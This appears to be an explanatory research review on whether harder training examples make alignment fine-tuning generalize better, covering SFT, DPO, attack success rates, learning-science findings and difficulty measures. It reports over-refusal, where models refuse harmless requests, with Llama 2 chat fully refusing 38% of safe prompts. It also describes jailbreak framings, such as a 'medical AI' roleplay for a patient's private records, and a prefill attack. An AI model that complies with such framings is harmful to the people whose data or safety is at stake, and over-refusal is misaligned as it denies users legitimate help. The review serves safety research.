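# Do harder training examples make aligned behaviour generalize more robustly?

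## The question and the training methods it concerns

Developers want large language models to help with ordinary requests, refuse dangerous ones and be honest about what they do not know. Much of this behaviour comes from fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples after a model has learned from a very large body of text. Those examples can't cover every request users will make, so the behaviour needs to generalize, which means holding up in situations unlike the examples. Harder examples might make it generalize better, though perhaps only in models that are already strong.

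For example, a developer can teach a model to refuse harmful requests by training it on blunt ones, such as a demand for the names of undercover agents, or on disguised ones. A disguised request, or jailbreak, hides the harmful part in a story or a role. One example in the WildJailbreak dataset addresses the model as a "medical AI" and asks it to fill in a named patient's therapy records, supposedly to help with her amnesia. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced that dataset, compared the two kinds of training. Each run started from Llama 2, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and mixed safety examples into the same general instruction data. The safety examples included harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones. The table gives the share of harmful test prompts that the model answered harmfully.

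| Safety examples in training | Blunt requests | Disguised requests | Jailbreak templates from another collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% |
| Blunt only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% |
| Disguised only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% |
| Both | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% |

The last column matters most because neither training set copied those templates, though some tactics probably overlap, since the training disguises came from tricks that real users had tried on chatbots. Training on disguised examples carried over to the templates much better than training on blunt ones. It carried over less well to blunt requests, a fifth of which still got a harmful answer, which is odd if a disguised request is just a harder version of the same exercise. It is also unclear how much harder the disguised requests were for this model, which answered most prompts of both kinds when trained without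 safety examples. The comparison used only one size of model, so the result may not hold for stronger or weaker ones.

### From pretraining to preferences

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in text from the web and other sources. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3, a model family whose makers published every stage of its training. A pretrained model has learned a great deal from this text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a pretrained model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals.

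Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) supplies the habit. The model trains on prompts paired with example responses and learns to reproduce the responses. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, training lowers the loss

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$ and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. This is the pretraining loss again, except that only the response tokens count. An SFT example of refusal is a harmful prompt with a written refusal. In WildJailbreak each disguised request even carries the refusal that GPT-3.5 had written for its blunt counterpart, so the model has to learn that two very different prompts call for the same reply. What SFT never contains is a bad response marked as bad.

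Preference pairs fill that gap. A pair is one prompt with two responses, one preferred and one rejected. People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they could not easily write a good one themselves, and other models now supply many of these judgments. Some developers skip the judging. According to Lambert, the preferred responses for Olmo 3 came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion.

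The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a reward model, a network that scores responses, to rank preferred responses above rejected ones. The language model then writes its own responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps the language model from exploiting quirks in the reward model's scoring. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, it can replace the reward model. This variant is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it as a pass-or-fail reward from fixed rules. A program can rarely check a response for honesty or for good judgement in a dilemma.

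Direct preference optimization (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the same objective, reward minus a penalty for drift, can be rewritten as a loss on the pairs themselves. It is easiest to read in two steps. First, let $g(y)$ be the amount by which the log-probability of a response $y$ has risen compared with a reference model:

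$$g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The loss then depends on how far the gain of the preferred response exceeds that of the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)$$

The symbols are these:

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs and $|\mathcal{D}|$ is their number, so the loss is an average over the pairs.
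- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser).
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to response $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same for the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model from before DPO.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference. A larger $\beta$ keeps it closer.
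- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1.

The gain $g$ measures how much a response's log-probability has changed since training began, and the loss falls as the preferred response's gain rises relative to the rejected one's. At the start, both gains are 0, so $\sigma(0)$ is one half and the loss on every pair is about 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 4 and lowers that of the rejected one by 6. The gains now differ by 10, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the expression inside $\sigma$ is 1 and the loss on that pair drops to about 0.31.

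Rafailov and colleagues point out that this loss gives more weight in the parameter updates to pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. In the example the weight is about 0.27, and it would be 0.73 if the gap were 10 in the wrong direction. This ordering is measured relative to the reference model, so the loss has no built-in preference for examples that were hard before training, which start with the same weight of one half as easy ones.

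The DPO loss also depends only on the gap between the changes in the preferred and rejected responses' log-probabilities. If the preferred response's falls by 6 and the rejected response's falls by 16, the loss is the same as if the first rose by 4 and the second fell by 6. Lambert notes that in practice DPO often lowers both probabilities, and the lost probability may go to responses that appear nowhere in the training data. No one has firmly established how this affects behaviour in new situations.

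Developers usually combine these methods. Olmo 3 went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused the first two stages, reports that they contain 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 DPO pairs. Some 2026 recipes also train separate specialist models and merge their skills into one model in a final stage. Experiments on difficulty are mostly much smaller and change a single stage. The base model is the model before that stage, and in some experiments it has already learned to follow instructions or to refuse.

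### How far a test lies from the training data

Researchers usually test a trained model on examples held back from training. This shows whether the model learned more than the particular examples it saw, but the held-back examples are of the same kind. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses prompts that differ in kind from the training examples. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used both kinds of test in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They held back about a fifth of their preference pairs, and they also tested the model on three separate collections of harmful prompts and against several attacks, one of which forces the model to begin its reply with the opening words of a harmful answer.

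"Differ in kind" covers at least three distances, and a result at one of them says little about the others.

**New wording** tests keep the task the same but change how it is presented. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) treats jailbreaks as a failure of invariance, in which the harmful intent is the same but the new framing alone moves the model away from refusal. Whether such a test is out of distribution (OOD) depends on the training data. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) restricted training to direct harmful requests and harmless ones so that jailbreaks would be new to the model. For a model trained on WildJailbreak's disguised requests, more requests of that kind would not be OOD.

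The test may be **a harder version of the training task**, as when a model trains on short arithmetic problems and is then tested on long ones. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* distinguishes two drops in performance. The generalization gap is the drop from the training examples to new examples of the same kind. The extrapolation gap is the further drop when the test differs from the training distribution, for example by being harder. A choice of training data can shrink one gap and widen the other.

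**A different kind of situation.** A model learns to refuse requests for weapons, and is then tested on whether it admits a mistake in its own work, or on how it advises someone torn between two duties. These tasks differ in more than wording, so if the lesson carries over, the model must have learned something more general than a rule about dangerous topics. This distance matters most for the hope that aligned behaviour will be robust, but it is much harder to test than the other two because people do not always agree on the right answer.

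These categories overlap, since disguising a request can also make it harder to recognise, but the results in the table above mainly concern new wording. They show that models can still refuse a request when it is reworded, which is useful, but they don't test whether aligned behaviour generalizes more broadly.

### Attack success and over-refusal

The percentages in that table are attack success rates: the share of adversarial harmful prompts that the model answers harmfully, so lower is better. *HarmBench* (2024), a widely used benchmark, writes the rate for $N$ test prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ as

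$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f(x_i), y),$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's response, $y$ is the harmful behaviour that the prompt tries to draw out, and $c$ is a classifier that returns 1 if the response shows that behaviour and 0 if it does not.

The formula doesn't reward useful answers, so a model that refuses every prompt gets a 0 in every term and a perfect score of 0%. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *XSTest* that such a model would be harmless but useless. They built a test for the opposite error, over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests, especially those that look harmful. Their 250 safe prompts include "Where can I buy a can of coke?" and questions about killing weeds in a garden. The largest Llama 2 chat model, with its original standing instructions, fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 22%.

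The opening comparison also looks different when over-refusal is counted. *WildTeaming at Scale* repeated the training on disguised requests but left out the harmless look-alikes. The resulting model was slightly better by attack success alone, which fell from 2.5% to 1.0% on disguised requests. But it refused 54.8% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, up from 2.8%.

Removing the harmless prompts also had a less expected effect. Attack success on the jailbreak templates from the other collection rose from 16.0% to 44.3%, close to the 49.3% for a model trained only on blunt harmful requests. So the advantage of disguised examples in the table seems to come largely from the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts in the same disguise. (Removing the harmless prompts presumably also shrank the training set, which may explain part of the increase.) An experiment that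 compares easy and hard harmful requests but ignores the harmless prompts used with them could mistake an effect of this contrast for an effect of difficulty.

Attack success rates are also less precise than they look, because they depend on a judgement about which answers are harmful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight common automatic judges on identical responses from two models under one type of attack. The rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two of the judges gave opposite results about which model was more vulnerable. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends that researchers also state whether a rate refers to single answers or to requests with at least one success among several attempts. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being harmful, ten attempts succeed at least once about 40% of the time. Comparisons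 within one study that uses one judge and one way of counting are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between studies, though even then a gap of two or three points deserves some suspicion.

### Average effects and the role of model strength

The question of whether harder examples help has two parts. The first is whether, on average across the models and tests researchers have tried, difficult training data produces behaviour that holds up better than easy data does. The second is whether the best difficulty changes with model strength, meaning how well the model already performs on that kind of task. Research on human learners gives a reason to ask the second question, since guidance that helps novices can stop helping or even do harm as they gain knowledge (the expertise reversal effect).

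The average effect of difficulty can differ from its effect on a particular model. Suppose hard examples raise a strong model's score on an OOD test by ten points and lower a weak model's by ten. The average effect is zero, and researchers who reported only that average would conclude that difficulty does not matter. Researchers who tested only one of the models would find a large effect and could easily mistake it for a general one.

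Difficulty also depends on the model. Suppose every model learns most from examples it gets wrong half the time. A strong model would then learn most from examples that a weak model nearly always fails, so on any fixed scale of difficulty it would appear to need harder data, even though the same rule applies to both. There would be a real dependence on strength only if strong models learned most at a higher or lower failure rate than weak models do. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring difficulty separately for each model, but many studies use one fixed score for all models.

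A clean experiment would vary example difficulty, model strength and the test's distance from the training data together, while holding constant the number of examples, their topics and the quality of their responses. Few studies come close to this, and the published findings conflict. *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning* describes earlier SFT results as often inconsistent or context-dependent, and *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, by Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, describes earlier results on preference data as contradictory.

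## What learning science found about difficulty and expertise

Research on people gives the best-developed reason to expect that strong and weak learners need different training. Much of this research rests on cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller and others built around the limits of working memory. Working memory holds what a person is currently thinking about, but it can handle only a few new items at once and soon loses them. Long-term memory has no practical limit, and people store knowledge there in organised patterns, or schemas, each of which they can bring to mind as a unit.

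Schemas change how demanding a task is. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* (Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of solving $2x + 5 = 3$. A novice may have to keep more than a dozen connected elements in mind, such as the 2, the $x$, the plus sign and the relations between them. An expert recognises the equation and its solution as one familiar pattern, which counts as a single element.

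The theory predicts that novices learn more from studying worked examples, which are problems with their solutions written out step by step, than from solving the same kind of problem unaided. Without a schema, novices have to search for a solution by trying one step after another and checking whether it helps. The search can take up so much of their working memory that they learn little from it, and a worked example spares them that search. Many experiments have found this effect, known as the worked-example effect.

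### When guidance stops helping

The advantage of worked examples tends to shrink as people learn, and can become a disadvantage. Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, explains this expertise reversal effect with the same theory. People who already have a schema for a task must reconcile the example's explanation with what they know, which uses working memory without teaching them anything new.

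Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller tested the idea by following the same trainees as they progressed from novices toward expertise. In a 2001 experiment, 17 trainees learned to write switching equations for relay circuits. These equations describe when a network of switches lets current through. One group studied worked examples, while the other explored by designing circuits with an on-screen template and then writing the equations for them. Both groups received the same intensive training between stages of the experiment. The worked-example group did better at first, but the exploration group overtook them after the training.

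The table gives effect sizes for this experiment and four similar ones. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A positive effect size means the group with more guidance did better.

| Methods compared | Novices | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring diagram with explanatory text, or diagram alone (fault-finding test) | 1.89 | −0.88 |
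| Animated diagram with narration, or diagram alone | 1.18 | −0.62 |
| Worked examples or exploration (switching equations) | 0.69 | −0.33 |
| Worked examples or problem solving (programs for relay circuits) | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Worked examples or problem solving (switching equations) | −0.26 | −0.75 |

Only the first three rows show a reversal. In the fourth, guidance still helped a little after training, but less than before. The trainees in the last row already knew something about the task, and guidance gave them no advantage even at the start.

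These experiments followed the same people throughout, so differences in talent between novices and experts can't explain the results. But the tasks also became more complex at each stage, so difficulty rose along with expertise. The groups were also small. With 17 people, the standard error of an effect size is about 0.5, so the −0.33 in the third row could easily be due to chance.

A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod makes the reversal much more convincing. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, an article for teachers, reports that the meta-analysis combined 176 effect sizes from 60 studies. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with more support, by 0.505 standard deviations, while those with a lot did better with less support, by 0.428. Both effects are medium-sized, and The eLearning Coach's *novice versus expert design strategies* notes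 that helping novices matters somewhat more than withholding help from experts.

The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. Most of the classic experiments used tasks with a definite procedure, such as circuits or algebra. When Nievelstein and colleagues (2013) had law students work on legal cases, worked examples helped the advanced students as well as the novices. Honesty and good judgement in a dilemma are probably more like legal cases than circuits, so even among people the reversal may be least reliable for the behaviour that alignment training is meant to teach.

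### Desirable difficulties

A separate line of research found that making practice harder often helps people learn. The psychologist Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" in 1994 for obstacles that slow people down during practice but improve what they remember and can apply later. These obstacles include spacing out study sessions, mixing topics, varying the conditions of practice and answering test questions instead of rereading.

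*Making Things Hard on Yourself, But in a Good Way* (Bjork and Bjork, 2011) describes an experiment in which students learned formulas for the volumes of solids such as a truncated cone. Some practised one kind of solid at a time, while others practised the kinds mixed together. A week later, the students who had mixed them solved 63% of new problems, and the others solved 20%. In another experiment, children threw beanbags at a target they couldn't see while throwing. Half always practised at the same distance, and the other half practised at shorter and longer distances. When the researchers later tested everyone at the first group's distance, the second group did better, although they had never practised at that distance.

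The beanbag result suggests that training can carry over to new situations, but it supports varied practice more than hard examples. In both experiments, the difficulty came from how the researchers arranged the practice. The mixed group in the first experiment did not get harder formulas.

Bjork and Bjork explain such results by distinguishing two strengths of a memory. Retrieval strength is how easily a person can recall something now, and storage strength is how well the person has learned it. Practice adds less to storage strength when retrieval strength is already high. This is why a second attempt straight after the first teaches little, and why some forgetting between sessions makes the next session more useful. It also means performance during training can be misleading. In an experiment on rapid arm movements, people who practised one movement at a time improved faster than people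 who practised three in random order. Ten days later, on a test in random order, the first group seemed to have learned almost nothing.

In *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice*, Bjork and Bjork (2020) write that a difficulty is desirable only if learners have enough background knowledge or skill to respond to it successfully, so the best level of difficulty depends on what they have already learned. Learners don't have to succeed every time, because a failed attempt can still make later study more effective if it brings relevant knowledge to mind.

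Chen and colleagues argue that cognitive load theory can predict where this limit lies. In two meta-analyses, the average benefit of testing was 0.50 and 0.56 standard deviations, but the benefit often disappears with complex material. In one set of experiments, primary school children learned to read a bus timetable. Those who only studied worked examples did better than those who studied an example and then solved a problem, but after a week's delay neither group did better than the other. Chen and colleagues suggest that learners need to study complex material several times before a test is useful. What counts as complex depends on the learner, so a more advanced learner may benefit from a test that would come too early for a novice.

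This agrees with the expertise reversal effect, since in both cases people who know more benefit from having to do more themselves. Neither line of research establishes how often a learner should fail.

### The 85 percent rule

In *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019) derived precisely how difficult training examples should be for a simple kind of learner. The learner sorts examples into two classes, such as by judging whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. Let $D$ be an example's distance from the decision boundary, where the two classes are indistinguishable. If most of the dots move together, $D$ is large and the example is easy.

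The learner perceives this distance imperfectly. It decides on the basis of $D + n$, where $n$ is random noise from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/b$. The number $b$ measures skill, since a more skilled learner has less noise. The learner makes a mistake when the noise is negative enough to push the sum below 0:

$$\text{error rate} = P(n < -D) = \Phi(-bD)$$

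Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below $z$.

Learning increases $b$. Wilson and colleagues assume that it works by gradient descent, which adjusts the learner's parameters in the direction that reduces the error rate fastest. The speed of learning from an example is then proportional to how much the error rate falls when skill rises slightly:

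$$-\frac{\partial}{\partial b}\,\Phi(-bD) = D\,\varphi(bD), \qquad \varphi(z) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-z^2/2}$$

This speed is low at both extremes. When $D$ is close to 0, the answer is nearly a coin flip and a little more skill hardly changes that. When $D$ is very large, the learner is almost always right already. To find the best distance in between, hold $b$ fixed and set the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero:

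$$\frac{\partial}{\partial D}\big[D\,\varphi(bD)\big] = \varphi(bD)\,\big(1 - b^2D^2\big) = 0$$

Since $\varphi$ is never zero, learning is fastest when $bD = 1$. The error rate there is $\Phi(-1)$, about 15.9%, so the learner is right about 84% of the time. The 85% in the rule's name is this figure rounded up.

The next table works this out for two learners, one with twice the skill of the other. Speed is the value of $D\,\varphi(bD)$.

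| Distance $D$ | Weaker learner ($b=1$): errors | Speed | Stronger learner ($b=2$): errors | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (hard) | 40.1% | 0.097 | 30.9% | 0.088 |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 0.176 | 15.9% | 0.121 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.242 | 2.3% | 0.054 |
| 2 (easy) | 2.3% | 0.108 | 0.003% | 0.0003 |

Both learn fastest at the same error rate, but the stronger learner needs harder examples to reach it.

The exact figure matters less than the name suggests. Wilson and colleagues show that, in the long run, learning is exponentially faster when examples get harder as the learner improves, keeping the error rate constant, than when they stay at one difficulty. This holds for any constant error rate between 0 and 50%. By their formula, a learner held at 31% errors would end up only about 15% less skilled than one held at the optimal rate for the same long period.

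The 16% figure also assumes a choice between two classes, Gaussian noise, and gradient descent on the error rate with one example at a time. The best error rate is 18% with Laplace noise and 25% with Cauchy noise. Fine-tuning a language model departs further from these assumptions, because the model can give an enormous number of different responses, it usually trains on batches, and SFT lowers a loss on token probabilities rather than an error rate. So there is no good reason to treat 16% as a target for fine-tuning.

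Wilson and colleagues tested the rule in simulations, not on people. In one simulation, a small neural network learned to sort images of handwritten digits, for example into odd and even. They held its training error rate at levels from 5% to 30%, and test accuracy peaked at or near the predicted level. Test accuracy differed by around ten percentage points between the best and worst levels. Other kinds of learning may have a different optimum. Van Mastrigt, van Leeuwen and colleagues hypothesised that people who learn a movement only from being told whether they succeeded would learn best at a 50% success rate, because it provides the most information, but would be most motivated at 80%.

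### What an expertise reversal would look like in fine-tuning

The difficulty of an example is easily confused with how much guidance the learner gets and how often the learner fails. A relay circuit is equally complex whether or not its solution is printed beside it, but a novice will fail much more often without the solution. A skilled engineer may fail less often on a complicated circuit than a beginner does on a simple one.

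The expertise reversal effect is about guidance. Applied literally to language models, it would predict that weak models gain more from demonstrations, as in SFT, and that strong models gain more from finding their own answers, as in reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward. It doesn't directly predict that strong models should train on harder prompts. In SFT, even the hardest prompt comes with a written response, so the model still gets a lot of guidance.

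At least in people, whether guidance helps depends on how difficult the material is as well as how much the learner already knows. Kalyuga describes a study in which middle-school students used a simulation of how gases behave. When the simulation dealt with two quantities at a time, adding pictures, such as a burner to represent temperature, helped students who knew little science and hindered those who knew more. When it dealt with three, which made it harder, the pictures helped both groups.

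A looser analogue would keep the effect's crossover but replace guidance with difficulty, so that hard examples would work better than easy ones for strong models and worse for weak models. This is a demanding standard, because it isn't met if hard examples are better for every model but help strong ones more. In that case, a developer could use hard examples throughout.

A difference in the size of the benefit is also weaker evidence, because it can depend on how researchers measure the benefit. Suppose that training on hard examples instead of easy ones lowers a weak model's attack success rate from 40% to 30% and a strong model's from 10% to 5%. The weak model's rate falls by more percentage points (ten against five), but the strong model's falls by a larger proportion (a half against a quarter). A crossover doesn't have this problem, because hard examples help one model and harm the other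 on either measure. Both effects must still be clearly larger than chance, and an experiment with 17 trainees is too small to show this.

A clear crossover would be a reason to give stronger models harder examples, but it would not show that they benefit from failing more often. The two learners in the 85 percent table show a crossover. The weaker one learns faster from examples at distance 1 than at 0.25, and the stronger one learns faster at 0.25, but both learn fastest at the same error rate. Researchers therefore need to measure difficulty separately for each model.

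## How to measure the difficulty of an example for a model

Researchers measure difficulty in many ways, and these measures often rate different examples as hard. The choice of measure can affect the result of training. *LLM Complexity* (2026) fine-tuned a small model on easy-to-hard schedules that differed only in the difficulty score, and the score it proposed gave the highest average accuracy.

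### Human ratings and the length of the solution

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) defines hard examples by whether people can label them correctly. Its measures include a question's school grade, an expert's rating from 1 to 3, and the kind of thinking required, on a scale that starts with remembering a fact. School grades cost nothing when the questions come from real exams, but expert ratings require paid annotators. Such ratings are a sensible guide to which examples people can label reliably, though a model may find different examples hard.

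Another simple measure is the length of the worked solution, in characters or reasoning steps, which is easy to compute once someone has written the solution. But *Reasoning Steps as Curriculum* (2025) points out that wordy phrasing makes a text longer without making the problem harder. Length is even less useful for refusals, because "I can't help with that" is equally short whether the request was blunt or cleverly disguised.

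### How often the model fails

The most direct measure is the pass rate. Researchers sample $K$ answers from the model and count the share that are correct or acceptable:

$$\text{pass rate}(x) = \frac{\text{number of acceptable answers to } x}{K}$$

The difficulty of a harmful request can be measured by its harmful rate, the share of sampled answers that a judge labels harmful. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (Gupta, Shah and Zhang, 2026) sampled 64 answers to each of 5,000 disguised requests from WildJailbreak and counted an answer as harmful if at least two of three automatic judges did. A request with 6 harmful answers has a harmful rate of 6/64, or 0.094.

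The experiment counted a prompt as "hard" if it was in the harder half of those that the model answered harmfully at least once but not always. For Llama 3 8B, this included prompts that the model handled safely nine times out of ten.

The pass rate and the harmful rate measure difficulty for one particular model, as a test of the role of model strength requires. Their main drawback is the amount of work they take. Scoring these prompts took 320,000 answers and nearly a million judgements, and scoring them for another model would require new answers and judgements.

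Even 64 samples leave a lot of uncertainty. The standard error of a rate of 0.094 is about 3.6 percentage points, so the true rate could be 5% or 15%. A prompt with a true rate of 1% would produce no harmful answers in 64 samples about half the time.

The harmful rate also ignores severity. A prompt that always produces a mildly offensive joke scores as harder than one that occasionally produces instructions for a weapon. Gupta and colleagues suggest that later versions should account for how severe and how varied the harmful answers are.

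Some researchers measure the model's uncertainty instead of using a judge. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) samples 20 answers per problem and averages quantities such as perplexity, which is high when the model gave low probability to the tokens it produced. This needs no answer key, but a model can be confidently wrong. For example, when a jailbreak fully succeeds, the model may produce a harmful answer with no sign of uncertainty.

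### Measures for preference pairs

A preference pair needs a different measure, because both responses are already written. The untrained model's DPO loss can't show which pairs are harder, because it is about 0.69 for every pair. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures difficulty by how late in training a model learns to separate the two responses.

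Let $g_t(y)$ be the value of the gain $g(y)$ in the DPO loss after $t$ training steps. The reward gap between the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ is then

$$\Delta_t = \beta\,[\,g_t(y_w) - g_t(y_l)\,]$$

The **learned step** is the earliest step after which this gap stays above a threshold, which Gao and colleagues set at 0.4. A higher learned step means a harder pair. They measured it only on pairs held back from training, so that it would not depend on when the model saw a pair. The order of difficulty of 300 test pairs was very consistent across 40 training runs with four models.

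Finding the learned step means testing the model after every update, which is too expensive for a large dataset. As a cheaper substitute, Gao and colleagues used **validation loss**, the DPO loss on a pair that the scoring model did not train on:

$$\text{validation loss} = -\log \sigma(\Delta)$$

They split the dataset in half at random, trained one model on each half, and scored each pair with the model that had not seen it. They did this three times and averaged the results. For each of the four models, the ranking by validation loss had a correlation of 0.92 or 0.93 with the ranking by learned step. This takes six extra training runs on half the data, or about three times the compute of training on the full dataset once.

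Validation loss measures how well training on the other pairs carries over to this one, so a pair can score as hard simply because it is unusual. For example, some of the pairs that Gao and colleagues found near the limit of a 7-billion-parameter model's ability involved translation from Japanese into Filipino, which might have been easier if the dataset had contained more such translations.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, rank pairs by the reward gap $\Delta$ and treat pairs with a smaller gap as harder. They compute the gap using a DPO-trained model and the version of it from before DPO. This takes only four forward passes per pair (two responses through two models) if a suitable scoring model already exists.

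Validation loss falls as the reward gap rises, so the two measures give the same ranking when they use the same scoring model. The table also shows the weight DPO gives a pair when it updates the scoring model.

| Reward gap $\Delta$ | Validation loss | Weight in the update |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (easy) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −3 (hard) | 3.05 | 0.95 |

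Yet Gao and colleagues discard the hardest pairs, while Qi and colleagues train on only the hardest tenth, and both report better results. One difference is that Gao and colleagues measure difficulty with copies of the model they will train, whereas Qi and colleagues measure it with a Llama 3 model and then train other models on the selected pairs.

Qi and colleagues defend their choice of pairs by arguing that, among pairs with a gap of zero or more, those with the smallest gap have the largest weight, so a model should learn the most from them. But these weights are for the scoring model. The model they then train with DPO starts with a weight of one half on every pair, so the argument does not show that it will learn more from the selected pairs.

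Kumar and colleagues use a cheaper measure that requires no training. Kumar and colleagues sample one answer $\hat y$ from the base model and compare it with the two responses in the pair. A small separate network turns each text into an embedding $e$, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine of two embeddings is close to 1 when the texts are similar. The **embedding margin** is

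$$m = \cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{y_w}) - \cos(e_{\hat y}, e_{y_l})$$

If the model's answer has a similarity of 0.8 to the safe response and 0.5 to the unsafe one, the margin is 0.3 and the pair is fairly easy. If the similarities are swapped, the margin is −0.3 and the pair is hard.

This measure is rough because it relies on a single answer, and another sample from the same model might be quite different. The network that Kumar and colleagues used also reads only the first 256 tokens of an answer, which could run to 512. They expect the cutoff to matter little because safety-relevant content usually comes early, but an answer that starts with a warning and then complies could look safer than it is.

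The margin at least puts all pairs on one scale. Curri-DPO, an earlier method that Kumar and colleagues build on, has a judge rank four responses to each prompt, then treats the best and worst as an easy pair and the best and second-best as a hard one. These labels don't account for differences between prompts, so an "easy" pair for one prompt may be harder than a "hard" pair for another.

### Difficulty estimated from thousands of models

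Exam designers have long faced the problem that a question's pass rate depends on who takes the exam. Item response theory deals with this by estimating the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the people together. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each question $i$ a difficulty $d_i$ and each test-taker $j$ an ability $a_j$. The probability of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_j - d_i)}}$$

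A model of ability 1 answers a question of difficulty 2 correctly with probability $1/(1+e^{1})$, or 27% of the time. A model of ability 3 answers it correctly 73% of the time. The stronger model would fail a question of difficulty 4 as often as the weaker model fails this one. The fixed difficulty $d_i$ is therefore different from the difficulty for a given model, which depends on $d_i - a_j$.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, applied the Rasch model to language models. They collected results from a public leaderboard, where 4,354 to 5,870 models had answered the questions in each of six datasets, and estimated the question difficulties and model abilities that best explained those results. The difficulty ranking of the questions hardly changed when they used only a quarter of the models. Two newer models left out of the estimates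 also did worse on the questions rated harder.

This method is cheap if the results already exist. Otherwise, someone has to run a great many models on every example.

The Rasch model also assumes that if question A has a higher difficulty than question B, every model is more likely to fail A. It therefore can't represent a question that is easy for most models but hard for one family because of a gap in its training. Kordi and colleagues tried more flexible versions that allow for lucky guesses or for some questions separating strong from weak models more sharply than others. These often gave strange results, and one version placed questions near the middle of the difficulty scale even though no model had answered them correctly.

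They then compared their estimates with human ratings and with length. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures put the questions in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. The table shows some of the highest and lowest values.

| Measure | Dataset | Correlation with estimated difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Length of answer | MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.56 |
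| Reasoning steps | GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.49 |
| Length of question | BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 0.42 |
| Reasoning steps | MATH | −0.08 |
| Length of answer | MuSR (puzzles in long stories) | −0.13 |
| Length of answer | MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | −0.28 |

Most of the other correlations were between −0.3 and 0.3, including those for school grades and expert ratings. In one question for eight-year-olds, pupils have to say what happens when a force pushes a rolling ball in the direction it is already moving. This question was in the hardest tenth of its dataset for the models, and two models with about 70 billion parameters got it wrong. A question for thirteen-year-olds about the drawbacks of dams was in the easiest tenth.

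The datasets probably exaggerate the disagreement between people and models. The MATH questions, for example, all came from the hardest of the dataset's five levels, and correlations tend to be weaker when the range of difficulty is narrow. People and models would surely agree more about a set that ran from simple sums to research problems. But within a typical training set, a human rating is a poor substitute for testing the model.

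### Different meanings of "hard" in alignment data

All these measures assume that it is clear what success would be. In alignment data, researchers call an example hard for at least five reasons:

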